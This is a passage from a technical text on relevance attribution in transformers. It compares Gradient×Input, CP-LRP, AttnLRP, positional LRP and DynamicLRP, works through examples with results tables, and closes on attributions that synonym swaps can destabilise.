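For any other component, the sum of the Gradient×Input scores measures how fast the output changes when all the inputs grow by the same small percentage. If raising every input by 1% raises the output by 1%, the scores add up to the output. If the output does not change, they add up to zero. If it rises by about 2%, as the product of two inputs does, they add up to twice the output. *LibraGrad* (Mehri, Soleymani Baghshah and Pilehvar, 2024) proves matching results for the parts of a network, counting the relevance of biases in the total. The sum of two parts that conserve relevance also conserves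 it, so residual connections do not break conservation by themselves. A product of two such parts doubles the relevance and a quotient reduces it to zero, and transformers contain both products and quotients.

### The collapse in LayerNorm

As noted earlier, LayerNorm's output hardly changes when its input grows. Let V be the variance of a token's features, and let ε now be the small constant that LayerNorm adds to the variance. If we multiply the token's vector x, with mean μ, by a factor c, the output before the learned scale and shift is

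c(x − μ) / √(c²V + ε).

If LayerNorm's input is multiplied by c, the derivative of its output with respect to c at c = 1 is the original output times ε/(V + ε), where V is the input's variance and ε is the small constant LayerNorm adds to it. Gradient×Input keeps only this fraction of the relevance, which is about 0.00001 if ε is 0.00001 and the variance is 1.

Ali and colleagues derive the same fraction, although their notation takes the mean and variance over a different axis. Standard LayerNorm normalizes each token's features separately. This makes the problem worse for token attribution, because relevance collapses at each token and the lost relevance does not move to another token.

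The individual features can still have large scores. Suppose a token's vector is (1, 1, −1, −1). Its mean is 0 and its variance is 1, so LayerNorm leaves it practically unchanged. If the target output is the first entry of the result, which is 1, the scores of the four features are 0.5, −0.5, 0 and 0, so the token's score, which is their sum, is 0. *Observable Propagation* (2023) explains this geometrically. The gradient of LayerNorm includes a projection that removes the direction of the centred input vector. Gradient×Input takes the dot product of the gradient with the input, and the projection has removed the component that would have contributed to it.

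### Residual connections and the final normalisation

If all relevance had to pass through LayerNorm, every token would score practically zero. In models that apply LayerNorm before each block, the residual connections bypass it, so the scores don't shrink to almost zero, but they no longer add up to the output.

Such models usually also normalise the last hidden vector before multiplying it by the unembedding matrix. *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers* (Kanavalau, Amo Alonso and Lall, 2026) shows that the gradient of a logit with respect to that vector is then orthogonal to the vector, ignoring the small constant ε. The Gradient×Input score of the last hidden vector is therefore zero, whatever the logit is.

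We can follow the total down from there. The vector that leaves a block is the vector that entered it plus the block's output. Scaling the entering vector does not change the block's output, because LayerNorm comes first. The total score of the entering vectors is therefore the total score of the leaving vectors minus the total score of the block's outputs. Starting at zero and repeating this for every block gives

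sum of token scores = −(sum of the scores of all attention and feed-forward outputs),

where each token's vector includes any position vector that the model adds to it. If the scores of the blocks' outputs came to 4, the token scores would come to −4, whether the logit was 2 or 20. The total can even have the wrong sign.

BERT also normalises the sum of the word, position and segment vectors before the first layer, so Gradient×Input on that sum gives each token a score of practically zero. Gradient×Input on the word vectors alone gives different scores, but for each token the combined scores of the position and segment vectors cancel them out.

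### The surplus in attention heads

An attention head multiplies values by weights that depend on the same tokens, so scaling the tokens changes the output in two ways. Ali and colleagues work out the effect on the total. Let x be the vectors that the head averages, qⱼ their attention scores at position j before the softmax, and yⱼ the output there. Then

total relevance of the inputs = total relevance of the outputs + 2 Σⱼ Covⱼ(qⱼ, x) · ∂f/∂yⱼ,

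where the covariance treats the attention weights at position j as probabilities. They state this for scores and vectors with an average of zero, but the general equation in their appendix reduces to the same covariance term without that assumption. The surplus can be positive or negative. It disappears if the scores are unrelated to the vectors, which is unlikely since the head computes the scores from the vectors.

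An attention head whose tokens are single numbers shows the surplus. The tokens are 1 and −1, the query is 1, and each attention score is the token times the query. The scores are therefore 1 and −1, the softmax gives weights of 0.881 and 0.119, and the output is 0.881 − 0.119 = 0.762. The covariance is 0.420. The second column of the table gives ordinary Gradient×Input, and the third gives Gradient×Input with the attention weights held constant, which is the correction described below. The last two columns give the drop in output when we set a token's number to zero and when we delete the token.

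| Part | Gradient×Input | Weights held constant | Set to zero | Delete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token 1 | 1.091 | 0.881 | 1.031 | 1.762 |
| Token −1 | 0.091 | −0.119 | 0.031 | −0.238 |
| Query | 0.420 | 0 | 0.762 | – |
| Sum | 1.602 | 0.762 | 1.823 | – |

The Gradient×Input scores add up to 1.602, which is the output plus twice the covariance. If the weights are held constant, the scores add up to the output, and the second token's score changes sign.

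Either sign is defensible. Deleting the second token leaves the head with only the first, and the output rises to 1, so by this test the second token was lowering the output. Setting the second token to zero raises its attention score from −1 to 0, which takes more weight away from the first token. The output falls slightly to 0.731, so by this test the second token was raising the output. The sign of the constant-weight score matches the deletion result, and the sign of Gradient×Input matches the zero-replacement result.

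Gradient×Input can describe the head poorly even when the surplus is small. If the query is 4, the softmax saturates, the output is 0.999, and the scores add up to 1.010. But the query gets a score of only about 0.005, although setting it to zero would make the two weights equal and reduce the output to 0.

### Holding the weights and the divisor constant

Ali and colleagues fix both problems by treating part of each component as a constant when they compute the explanation. In an attention head, the constants are the attention weights. The head then becomes a linear layer whose weights happen to be the attention weights aⱼᵢ, and the epsilon rule with ε = 0 gives

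R(xᵢ) = Σⱼ xᵢaⱼᵢ / (Σₖ xₖaⱼₖ) · R(yⱼ),

applied to each feature separately. No relevance goes to the queries, or to the tokens in their role as keys.

Treating LayerNorm's standard deviation as a constant leaves two linear steps, subtracting the mean and multiplying by a fixed number. For the vector (1, 1, −1, −1), this changes the four scores from 0.5, −0.5, 0 and 0 to 0.75, −0.25, 0.25 and 0.25, which add up to the output of 1.

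These rules can be implemented with detach, a function in libraries such as PyTorch that returns the same number but makes the backward pass treat it as a constant. The researcher detaches the attention weights in every head and the standard deviation in every LayerNorm, then runs ordinary Gradient×Input. The model's predictions stay the same. Because the backward pass has less to compute, the modified version took 0.012 seconds per film review, against 0.017 for the ordinary one. Later papers call this method CP-LRP, for conservative propagation.

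CP-LRP does not correct for the smooth activation functions in many feed-forward blocks, which also break conservation. GELU, for instance, turns an input of 1 into 0.84, but its slope there is 1.08, so Gradient×Input passes back about 29% too much relevance. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* adds a rule that treats the ratio of the function's output to its input as a constant. It also proves that the detach method gives the same scores as the explicit LRP rules.

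Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues (2026) apply such rules to image transformers in *HiLRP*. They warn that leaving even one normalisation layer without its rule can reduce each token's total to exactly zero. The software raises no error when this happens. For example, one common library defines its own versions of the normalisation layers, so a rule written for the standard version is not applied to them. The HiLRP program therefore stops if any normalisation layer runs without its rule.

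### Tests of the two rules

Ali and colleagues tested the rules on nine datasets. Seven were text: two sets of film reviews (SST-2 and IMDB), three tasks on tweets and two on emotion or sentiment in dialogue. For these they trained transformers that started with BERT's pretrained embeddings. The review models had modest accuracies of 81.3% on SST-2 and 88.1% on IMDB. The other two datasets were handwritten digits cut into patches (MNIST) and molecules, for which they used a graph transformer.

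Ali and colleagues first plotted the sum of the scores against the model's output on SST-2 and MNIST. With both rules, the points lay close to the diagonal, with mild deviations that they attribute to biases. The sums from ordinary Gradient×Input matched the outputs much less well, and on MNIST they were almost anticorrelated with them. Ali and colleagues call this surprising and don't explain it.

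Two perturbation tests followed. The activation test starts with a text of only unknown-word tokens and restores the real words, highest score first. A good ranking quickly raises the probability of the correct class, so a larger area under the curve is better. The pruning test replaces words with unknown-word tokens, starting with those whose scores are closest to zero, and measures how far the logits move; less movement is better.

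| Method | SST-2, activation | IMDB, activation | Hateful tweets, activation | SST-2, pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.664 | 0.673 | 0.640 | 3.97 |
| Gradient×Input | 0.847 | 0.920 | 0.772 | 2.10 |
| Attention rule only | 0.855 | 0.911 | 0.797 | 2.02 |
| LayerNorm rule only | 0.907 | 0.935 | 0.829 | 1.78 |
| Both rules | 0.908 | 0.939 | 0.838 | 1.56 |

The two rules together did best on all nine datasets in both tests, ahead of rollout and the other attention-based scores. Most of the gain came from the LayerNorm rule, which alone accounted for nearly all of the improvement in the activation test on SST-2. The attention rule alone helped less and sometimes hurt. It lowered the activation score on IMDB and made the pruning result slightly worse than plain Gradient×Input on three other datasets. It was more useful in combination, at least for pruning on SST-2, where adding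 it to the LayerNorm rule reduced the error from 1.78 to 1.56.

### The total and the ranking

Multiplying all the scores by the same number can make them add up to the model's output, unless they sum to zero. According to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, two earlier versions of LRP for transformers enforced conservation with such a rescaling as a final step. If the factor is positive, the ranking of the tokens stays the same, so enforcing conservation this way can't have improved it. A method that gave every token an equal share of the output would also conserve perfectly, but we would learn nothing about the model from it.

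The MNIST results show that attributions can do well in the activation test without adding up to the output. Gradient×Input scored 0.942, compared with 0.948 for the conserving version, even though its totals were almost anticorrelated with the output. Nishankar and colleagues found something similar on four image models. An LRP method with missing rules produced heat maps that added up to 0.00, but the highest-scoring pixel still fell on the right object in 80% to 93% of images, compared with 96% to 98% for their own method. Their own method's totals were also far from exact, at 13% to 38% of the logit.

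Whether the corrected rules rank tokens better seems to depend on the model. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* used a subject–verb agreement test to check how often the subject was among the two highest-scoring tokens. On GPT-2 small, it was in 26% of sentences with Gradient×Input, about the same as with random scores (28%), and in 74% with LRP that treats attention weights as constant. This is strong evidence that some part of the correction matters a lot for GPT-2. On BERT-base, however, the rate was 78% with the norm of the plain gradient and only 69% with LRP, even though gradient norms aren't meant to add up to anything.

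Mehri and colleagues found the opposite effect in an image transformer. They removed parts of the image in order of score and measured how much the model's accuracy fell on four datasets. Ali and colleagues' rules did worse than ordinary Gradient×Input on all four, averaging 33.9 against 37.0, where higher is better. Mehri and colleagues' own version of Gradient×Input, which also treats part of the activation function as constant, averaged 38.1. Perhaps the two original rules are incomplete for that model. But correcting two of the three components made the ranking worse, which needs explaining if better conservation is expected to bring a better ranking.

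### What constant attention weights leave out

The attention rule ignores the effect of queries and keys on the output, and checking the total cannot detect this omission. In the one-number example, the query made the head attend mostly to the first token, and a query of zero would have made the output zero. The rule still attributes none of the output to the query, because it takes the attention weights as given and divides the output among the tokens. The tests of attribution patching showed that ordinary gradients already miss some important queries and keys, and holding the attention weights constant removes the gradient through them entirely.

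The scores also stop measuring sensitivity. If the second token's value rises from −1 to −0.9, treating the attention weights as constant predicts that the output will rise by 0.012. It falls by 0.009, because the token now receives more attention. The ordinary gradient predicts this fall correctly. CP-LRP's contributions therefore add up, but they no longer accurately describe how small changes in the input affect the output.

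There is a case for treating the attention weights as constant. Nishankar and colleagues report that doing so preserved 82% of the relevance in their tests, against 29% for the softmax rule of AttnLRP, a variant that also passes relevance to the queries and keys. The value route may be all that matters to someone who wants to know which tokens supplied the information that a head passed on, but it doesn't explain why the head selected those tokens.

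Ali and colleagues used their method to explain the difference between the positive and negative outputs of a DistilBERT sentiment model, and compared the scores of people's names. They found no consistent difference between male and female names, but "lee", "barry" and "coen" pushed reviews most strongly towards positive, while "saddam hussein", "castro" and "chan" pushed them towards negative. They argue that relevance scores separate a name's contribution from that of the surrounding words without requiring invented test sentences.

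The scores suggest which names to investigate. But a name can also affect a rating by changing how much the model attends to other words, such as "brilliant" or "dull", and the scores miss that effect because they are computed with constant attention weights. A name could therefore have a score near zero and still change the rating.

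## Competing relevance rules for attention layers

CP-LRP gives queries and keys no relevance. *AttnLRP* (Achtibat et al., 2024) proposes rules that also send relevance back through the attention weights. AttnLRP did better than CP-LRP in the paper's own tests, but later work found CP-LRP's attributions closer to those from leave-one-out.

### How AttnLRP divides relevance

A head's output at position j is the sum of the products aⱼᵢvᵢ, where aⱼᵢ is an attention weight and vᵢ a value vector. AttnLRP first shares the output's relevance among these products in proportion to their size, as the epsilon rule does. Each product then gives half of its relevance to the weight and half to the value. If we leave out the small stabilising constant, the weight receives

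R(aⱼᵢ) = Σₚ aⱼᵢvᵢₚ / (2oⱼₚ) · R(oⱼₚ),

where p runs over the features of the output o. Achtibat and colleagues derive the equal split from the Shapley value with zero as the reference. Setting either factor to zero makes the product zero, so the two factors play the same role. Without the 2 in the denominator, the rule would hand out the relevance twice.

Next, relevance passes from the attention weights to the scores that went into the softmax. For a score zᵢ that produced the weight sᵢ,

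R(zᵢ) = zᵢ (R(sᵢ) − sᵢ Σₖ R(sₖ)).

This formula multiplies the derivative of the softmax by its input. The results usually don't add up to the incoming relevance, and a bias term absorbs the difference. Achtibat and colleagues argue that the softmax needs such a term because it gives each of N tokens a weight of 1/N even when all the scores are zero. They count the absorbed relevance as preserved, but no token receives it.

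Finally, each score is a product of a query and a key, so each gets half of the score's relevance. For LayerNorm, AttnLRP treats the divisor as a constant, as CP-LRP does.

The one-number head from the previous section illustrates the result. With tokens 1 and −1 and a query of 1, its output is 0.762.

| Part | Gradient×Input | CP-LRP | AttnLRP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token 1 | 1.091 | 0.881 | 0.493 |
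| Token −1 | 0.091 | −0.119 | −0.007 |
| Query | 0.420 | 0 | 0.105 |
| Sum | 1.602 | 0.762 | 0.591 |

The bias term absorbs the missing 0.171, or 22% of the output. The AttnLRP scores equal half of the part of Gradient×Input that flows through the values plus a quarter of the part that flows through the queries and keys. This holds for any single head if the stabilising constant is negligible. The fractions depend only on the number of factors in each product, so they are the same for every trained model.

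AttnLRP also depends on the derivative of the softmax, so it doesn't fix saturation. If the query is 4, the output is 0.999 and the query gets a score of 0.001, although setting the query to 0 would reduce the output to 0. The bias term absorbs almost half of the output's relevance. Achtibat and colleagues note that relevance can vanish in a saturated softmax, but say that the value path avoids this problem inside attention. Some relevance does reach the tokens through the value path, but the query still gets almost none.

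Earlier variants of LRP had no bias term and passed all the relevance back through the softmax. This can assign relevance to a score of zero, and the next step back then divides by that zero. Achtibat and colleagues compared rules on LLaMa 2-7B, using a question about how high an expedition climbed on Mount Everest in 1922. Token scores from AttnLRP and CP-LRP lay between −4 and 4, while scores from two rules without a bias term reached about 10¹⁵ and looked like random noise.

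### The evidence for AttnLRP

Achtibat and colleagues argue that CP-LRP's token scores are less faithful because it can't attribute anything to queries and keys. In the Everest example, the model had to complete a number that began "8,". AttnLRP gave its highest score to the correct next token in the article, while CP-LRP concentrated on the start-of-sequence token, a common attention sink.

For a larger test, they set token embeddings to zero in order of score, once from highest to lowest and once from lowest to highest, and measured the area between the two curves of the model's logit. A larger area is better. They tested LLaMa 2-7B on film reviews (IMDB) and on predicting the next word of Wikipedia articles, using 4,000 texts from each. For question answering, they checked how often the highest-scoring token was part of the correct answer.

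| Method | IMDB | Wikipedia | Questions, Mixtral 8x7B | Questions, Flan-T5-XL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | −0.01 | −0.07 | 3% | 3% |
| Gradient×Input | 0.12 | 0.18 | 56% | 60% |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.23 | 4.05 | 68% | 10% |
| Rollout weighted by gradients | 1.61 | 9.79 | 91% | 94% |
| CP-LRP | 1.72 | 7.85 | 50% | 91% |
| AttnLRP | 2.50 | 10.93 | 96% | 94% |

The question-answering test assumes that the model relies only on the answer in the text, which Achtibat and colleagues acknowledge is not entirely accurate. AttnLRP also performs best on the deletion tests, which don't require this assumption.

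However, much of its lead over CP-LRP has nothing to do with attention. The feed-forward blocks of LLaMa 2 and Mixtral multiply two vectors together, one of which acts as a gate on the other. Mixtral also has a router, which uses a softmax to weight several alternative feed-forward blocks. Ali and colleagues had not discussed either component, so Achtibat and colleagues extended CP-LRP themselves by treating the gates and routing weights as constants. They then replaced the CP-LRP rules with AttnLRP rules one component at a time:

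| Components using AttnLRP rules | IMDB | Wikipedia | Questions, Mixtral |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.72 | 7.85 | 50% |
| Attention | 2.09 | 9.49 | 70% |
| Attention and gates | 2.50 | 10.93 | 78% |
| Attention, gates and router | – | – | 96% |

The attention rules account for 43% to 53% of the improvement, although the shares might differ if the components were replaced in another order. On Flan-T5-XL, where Achtibat and colleagues changed only the attention rules, the improvement was about three points.

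In image transformers, the choice of attention rule mattered even less. Gradients in these models are noisy, so Achtibat and colleagues used a rule for linear layers that gives extra weight to contributions with the same sign as the output. This rule raised CP-LRP's score on one model from 2.53 to 6.06, and AttnLRP with the same rule scored 6.19. Achtibat and colleagues recommend skipping the softmax in such models if speed is a priority.

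AttnLRP also scores components inside the model. For the prompt "The ice bear lives in the", Achtibat and colleagues used it to find a neuron in Phi-1.5 that responds to text about cold places. Switching this neuron off and strongly amplifying one related to sweets changed the model's answer from the Arctic to a candy store. This shows that the neurons can affect the output, but the example was hand-picked, and strongly amplifying a neuron might change the answer even if that neuron had played little part in the original prediction.

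### Different scores for the same function

*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that AttnLRP violates implementation invariance, the requirement that two networks computing the same function receive the same attributions. Gradients, Integrated Gradients and leave-one-out satisfy this requirement because they depend only on the function. Sundararajan and colleagues had already shown that rearranging a network's ReLUs can make LRP violate it, and the 2025 paper shows that multiplication alone is enough to cause a violation.

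Their example is y = x₁x₂x₃, with inputs 2, 3 and 4 and an output of 24. A computer can multiply either the first two numbers or the last two first. If it computes (x₁x₂)x₃, the equal split gives 12 to x₃ and 12 to the product x₁x₂, which is then divided into 6 for x₁ and 6 for x₂. If it computes x₁(x₂x₃), x₁ gets 12, and x₂ and x₃ get 6 each.

| Method | x₁ = 2 | x₂ = 3 | x₃ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
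| Equal split, (x₁x₂)x₃ | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Equal split, x₁(x₂x₃) | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| Leave-one-out | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| Shapley value from zero | 8 | 8 | 8 |

The Shapley value justifies the equal split for a single product. But when AttnLRP applies the split twice in a row, the result is no longer the Shapley value of the whole function.

Linear attention, a variant without the softmax, has the same structure. Programmers can compute it as either (QKᵀ)V or Q(KᵀV), where Q, K and V are the matrices of queries, keys and values, and they choose whichever is faster. AttnLRP gives half of the relevance to the values if they use the first version, but to the queries if they use the second.

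You et al. tested this on a small network that classifies images of handwritten digits. They shrank the images to 14 × 14 pixels and treated each pixel as a token. The two versions of the network had the same weights and an accuracy of 85%, but their AttnLRP scores had a correlation of only 0.79 with each other. The scores' correlations with leave-one-out were 0.07 and −0.07, so neither set of scores predicted the effect of removing a pixel well. Integrated Gradients gave identical scores for both versions, but its correlation with leave-one-out was −0.37. Implementation invariance therefore doesn't guarantee agreement with leave-one-out.

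One could defend some violations of implementation invariance, since two networks that reach the same answer through different learned steps should perhaps have different explanations. But this doesn't justify attributions that change with the order of a matrix multiplication, because the network didn't learn that order.

The experiment shows that the shares of the queries, keys and values depend on where they enter the calculation. It doesn't show that AttnLRP gives inconsistent scores for ordinary language models, because standard attention has a softmax between the two products, which prevents this regrouping.

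### Agreement with leave-one-out in BERT

You and colleagues then compared the two LRP methods on BERT-base models that classify film reviews as positive or negative. For leave-one-out, they hid one token at a time with the attention mask and measured the change in the logit of the predicted class. The table gives the average Pearson correlation with these changes. It also gives a deletion score, the gap between the curves for removing the lowest-scoring and the highest-scoring tokens first. Higher values are better in every column.

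| Method | Correlation, SST | Correlation, IMDB | Deletion, SST | Deletion, IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 3.14 |
| Integrated Gradients | −0.05 | 0.00 | 0.12 | −0.72 |
| Attention rollout | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.35 | 1.47 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.83 | 6.36 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.26 | 0.79 | 6.75 |

On the short SST texts, CP-LRP agrees with leave-one-out much better than AttnLRP does. On the longer IMDB reviews, the two are practically equal. In the deletion results, AttnLRP is slightly ahead on SST, and CP-LRP on IMDB.

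The deletion scores also raise doubts about using leave-one-out as the standard. Both LRP methods beat leave-one-out, by a factor of two on IMDB. This may be partly because the IMDB deletion test removed blocks of 16 tokens, while leave-one-out removes a single token. Leave-one-out also gives low scores to words that repeat the same verdict, as words in long reviews often do. A method that correlates highly with leave-one-out predicts the effect of removing single words, which is only one aspect of what the model computed.

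The way You and colleagues normalised the scores might also have affected the correlations. They divided the scores for each text by their total, which reverses the sign of the correlation for that text if exactly one of the two totals being compared is negative. AttnLRP's softmax rule lets some relevance disappear, so its totals may be less reliable than CP-LRP's. Correlations calculated without this normalisation would be useful.

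You et al. blame the softmax rule for AttnLRP's lower correlation on SST. They argue that when all the attention scores are equal, LRP spreads relevance evenly over inputs that may not matter. This doesn't hold for scores near zero, because the rule multiplies by the score and so gives it almost no relevance. More convincingly, they argue that the rule relies on a linear approximation, which can't predict the large change in attention when a token is removed.

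To find where the problem arises, they replaced AttnLRP's attention rules with CP-LRP's in some of BERT's 12 layers. On SST, changing the last six layers raised the correlation from 0.22 to 0.55, slightly above full CP-LRP, while changing the first six raised it only to 0.29. The best deletion score, 0.98, came from keeping AttnLRP's rules only in the first layer. On IMDB, by contrast, changing the first seven layers raised the correlation from 0.25 to 0.30, while changing only the last two lowered it to 0.20. Mixing the two sets of rules can therefore work better than using either set alone, but the best mixture depends on the dataset.

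This experiment doesn't isolate the softmax rule. Switching to CP-LRP removes the relevance of queries and keys, but it also doubles the share that goes to the values, so the improvement on SST could come from either change. A variant that halved the values' share but ignored the softmax would separate the two effects.

You et al. also acknowledge that BERT was the only full transformer they tested, and that hiding tokens with the attention mask may produce inputs unlike those the model saw in training. Achtibat et al. had tested much larger models, most of them decoders, and removed tokens by setting their embeddings to zero. The two papers also used different measures, so their results don't directly contradict each other. The SST result may not carry over to decoders.

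### Relevance for position

Attention alone does not account for word order, so transformers need a separate way to represent position. BERT and GPT-2 add a learned position vector to each token's embedding. Llama models use rotary encoding, which rotates each query and key by an angle that depends on its position. In *Revisiting LRP*, Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025) argue that LRP methods are wrong to give position no relevance.

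When a model uses position vectors, its first layer receives the sum of each token's word vector and position vector. If we divide the relevance of this sum between the two and report only the word's share, the scores no longer add up to the output. Bakish and colleagues measured the missing share in three sizes of DeiT, an image transformer, and found 17%, 22% and 9%. No relevance is lost if we report the relevance of the whole sum for each token, so that the token's score includes its position.

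With rotary encoding, standard LRP treats the rotation as a constant, so all the relevance of a rotated query passes to the query itself. Bakish and colleagues treat the rotation as another factor in a product and give it half. The relevance of position i in one layer is then

R(positionᵢ) = ½ R(rotated queryᵢ) + ½ R(rotated keyᵢ).

They collect this relevance separately in every layer and add it to the ordinary AttnLRP score of token i.

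One argument for giving position its own relevance relies on a calculation that leaves out the softmax. The example is an attention head whose queries and keys are zero and whose values all equal the same constant, b. Standard LRP gives every token a score of zero, and the argument is that this is unfaithful because the output depends on position. With a softmax, the attention weights add up to 1 and the output is b whatever the positions are, so zero is the right score.

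Their rule for rotary encoding also depends on how someone writes the function. Rotating the query and key by their own positions gives the same attention score as rotating only the key by the difference between the positions. In the first version, the query, the key and the two rotations each get a quarter of the score's relevance. In the second, the query gets half, and the key and the single rotation get a quarter each. Once position receives relevance, the problem that You and colleagues found in linear attention also appears in ordinary softmax transformers.

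Bakish and colleagues prove that their rules conserve relevance if the underlying LRP method does. But the proof applies to the sum of all the scores, while their final method adds up only the positive ones. If a token's features have relevances of 5 and −3, the full sum is 2 and the positive sum is 5. The final scores therefore don't add up to the output, and they can't show that a word counted against the prediction.

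Bakish and colleagues tested the method on LLaMa 2-7B with IMDB reviews. They added words in order of score in one test and removed the least relevant words first in the other, much as Ali and colleagues had done. In both tests, they measured the area under the activation curve (higher is better) and the error in the logits (lower is better).

| Method | Adding, area | Adding, error | Removing, area | Removing, error |
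|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 0.779 | 7.629 | 0.777 | 6.548 |
| Position only | 0.771 | 6.792 | 0.771 | 6.823 |
| Full method | 0.796 | 6.521 | 0.790 | 6.325 |
| Full method without separate positive sums | 0.759 | 7.124 | 0.758 | 7.158 |

The full method beats AttnLRP on all four measures. Without the step that collects positive relevance separately in each layer, it does worse than AttnLRP on three. The improvement thus seems to depend on that step, which breaks conservation. Bakish and colleagues don't report whether summing only positive relevance would also improve AttnLRP, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from position.

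Results on other models were mixed. On the smaller Tiny-LLaMA, the full method reduced the error when adding words by 39%. (The paper's text reports a 51% reduction, but that figure matches the position-only scores.) The full method's error when removing words was slightly higher than AttnLRP's (4.082 against 4.030). On LLaMa 3-8B without fine-tuning, it reduced the error by about 8% for multiple-choice questions and 3% for predicting the next word.

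The formula above suggests why scores for position alone do almost as well as AttnLRP. Before the method drops the negative parts, a token's "position" score is half of the relevance that reaches its rotated query and key. The score therefore measures how much the token was involved in directing attention, including through its content. But the method assigns this relevance to the input token at the same position, even in later layers, where the vector at that position contains information from many tokens. Raw attention weights have the same problem.

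### Rules for operations and totals that add up

New architectures tend to need new LRP software. Lee and Millan Arias (2025), in *Always Keep Your Promises*, try to avoid this with DynamicLRP, which has a rule for each basic operation, such as addition or matrix multiplication, instead of for each type of layer. It follows the record of operations that software such as PyTorch keeps for computing gradients.

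This record doesn't always contain the numbers that LRP needs. For example, the derivative of a + b is 1 for both inputs, so PyTorch doesn't store a or b, but LRP needs them to divide the relevance. DynamicLRP postpones the division, continues back through the record until it finds stored values from which it can recompute a and b, and then completes the postponed steps.

With rules for 47 types of operation, DynamicLRP covered 31,440 of the 31,465 operations in 15 models, including language, image and audio models. This coverage does not show that the rules give faithful scores. Lee and Millan Arias tested faithfulness on four models. The highest-scoring token was part of the correct answer for 93.7% of questions with RoBERTa-large and 95.1% with Flan-T5-large. On an image transformer, DynamicLRP skipped the softmax, as CP-LRP does. It matched AttnLRP's deletion score of 1.46 and processed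 9.7 images per second, compared with AttnLRP's 6.0, but used more memory.

DynamicLRP therefore makes existing attention rules easier to apply but doesn't settle which one is right. It may also make the scores depend more on how the program is written. For a sum, Lee and Millan Arias suggest dividing relevance in proportion to absolute values. Suppose the program adds 5, −4 and 1, which total 2, and the relevance to divide is also 2. If it adds 5 and −4 first, the last number gets a relevance of 1. If it adds −4 and 1 first, the last number gets 0.15. The epsilon rule gives it 1 in both cases. Transformers add the output of every block to the residual stream, so the choice of rule for sums could matter a good deal.

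Nishankar and colleagues also build HiLRP, their method for image transformers, from a few basic operations. For attention, however, they chose CP-LRP's rule because it preserved far more relevance in their tests than AttnLRP's softmax rule. One would expect the large loss under AttnLRP if the softmax in each layer can absorb up to half of the relevance that enters its attention heads.

Nishankar and colleagues found that better conservation only modestly improved localisation, which is how often the highest-scoring pixel falls on the right object, as their heat maps that added up to zero showed. On EfficientViT, a model with linear attention, HiLRP scored 0.97 and competing methods 0.55. But they warn that when objects are large and centred, a fixed blob in the middle of the picture scores nearly perfectly without using the image. Neither localisation nor a good total can therefore show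 whether a rule divides relevance correctly.

### Choosing where to attend and reading what is there

An attention head computes a weight for each token and uses these weights to combine the tokens' value vectors. CP-LRP treats the attention weights as constants and assigns relevance only to the value vectors. AttnLRP always assigns half of the relevance to the weights, then loses the part that the softmax rule can't assign. Positional LRP moves some of the weights' relevance from queries and keys to positions. Gradient×Input assigns the full relevance to both the weights and the value vectors, which is one reason its relevance scores add up to the wrong total.

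None of these rules measures how much the output depends on where a head attends. Suppose two heads both put nearly all their attention on the first of two tokens. In the first head, both tokens have a value of 1, so the output would be 1 wherever the head attended. In the second, the values are 1 and −1, so the output is close to 1 only because the attention is on the first token. CP-LRP assigns the values a total relevance of about 1 in both heads and assigns none to the query. AttnLRP assigns the values about 0.5 in both heads and almost none to the query. Yet setting the query to zero would leave the first head's output at 1 and reduce the second's to 0.

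In the CV screener, an applicant's name might change the rating by directing attention towards an employment gap, and CP-LRP would miss this effect. AttnLRP can in principle detect it but is likely to miss it in saturated heads. A more direct test is to run the model on the same CV with a different name, then copy the attention weights from that run into the original run while keeping the original value vectors at the patched heads. If the rating changes, the name affected it at least partly by changing where the model attended.

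## Attributions that change when the prediction does not

An attribution method is stable if similar inputs with the same prediction get similar attribution scores. Suppose an auditor changes "led a team" to "managed a team" in a CV and the screener's rating stays the same. If the attribution ranks the applicant's degree highest in the first version and the applicant's name highest in the second, the auditor has two explanations for what looks like one decision. *Estimating the Adversarial Robustness of Attributions in Text with Transformers* (2022) follows Jacovi and Goldberg in treating stability as a condition of faithfulness.

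Ivankay, Girardi and colleagues (2022), in *Fooling Explanations in Text Classifiers*, define the robustness of an attribution A at a text s by its worst case:

r = 1 − max d(A(s′), A(s)), with d = (1 − ρ) / 2,

where s′ runs over texts close to s that get the same predicted class, and ρ is the Pearson correlation between the two sets of scores. A method can therefore be stable under most rewordings and still get a low r because of one.

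### Comparing scores for two texts

Researchers use Pearson's correlation to compare two attributions' scores and Spearman's or Kendall's to compare their rankings. They also count how many of the top-ranked words the two attributions share. These results have to be compared with what chance would produce. Two randomly chosen halves of a sentence share half their words on average, so an overlap of 0.6 between the top halves is close to chance.

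Rank correlations also give every word the same weight, so a low correlation can come entirely from words that hardly matter. In a 20-word review, for example, two words might determine the prediction while the other 18 have scores near zero. If two attributions rank the same two words first, in the same order, but order the other 18 at random, Kendall's τ averages only 0.19 and Spearman's correlation 0.27.

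The smallest change to a text is usually a different word, so someone has to decide which words count as similar. Ivankay and colleagues allowed substitutions but no insertions or deletions. A replacement word may also split into a different number of tokens than the original. If a tokeniser cuts "exasperating" into three pieces with scores of 0.6, −0.2 and −0.1, the word could get their average (0.1), their sum (0.3) or the score with the largest absolute value (0.6). *Perturbing Inputs for Fragile Interpretations in Deep Natural Language Processing* (Sinha, Chen and colleagues, 2021) used the score with the largest absolute value because averaging diluted the scores. Only the sum keeps the total unchanged, as conservation requires.

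### Synonym swaps in text classifiers

Ivankay and colleagues tested gradient norms, Integrated Gradients (IG) and attention weights on BERT, RoBERTa, XLNet and three older architectures. The five datasets covered news topics, fake news and three kinds of review. To alter the attributions, they first find the words whose masking changes the attribution most. They then try up to 15 near-synonyms for each word and keep the one that changes the attribution scores most without changing the predicted class.

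The search lowered the correlation much more than random synonym swaps did for every dataset, model and method. No architecture was clearly more stable than the others for gradients or IG. In BERT, attention weights changed more in later layers than in earlier ones. Swaps found for one model and method also changed the scores of others, though less, so an attacker doesn't need access to the target model.

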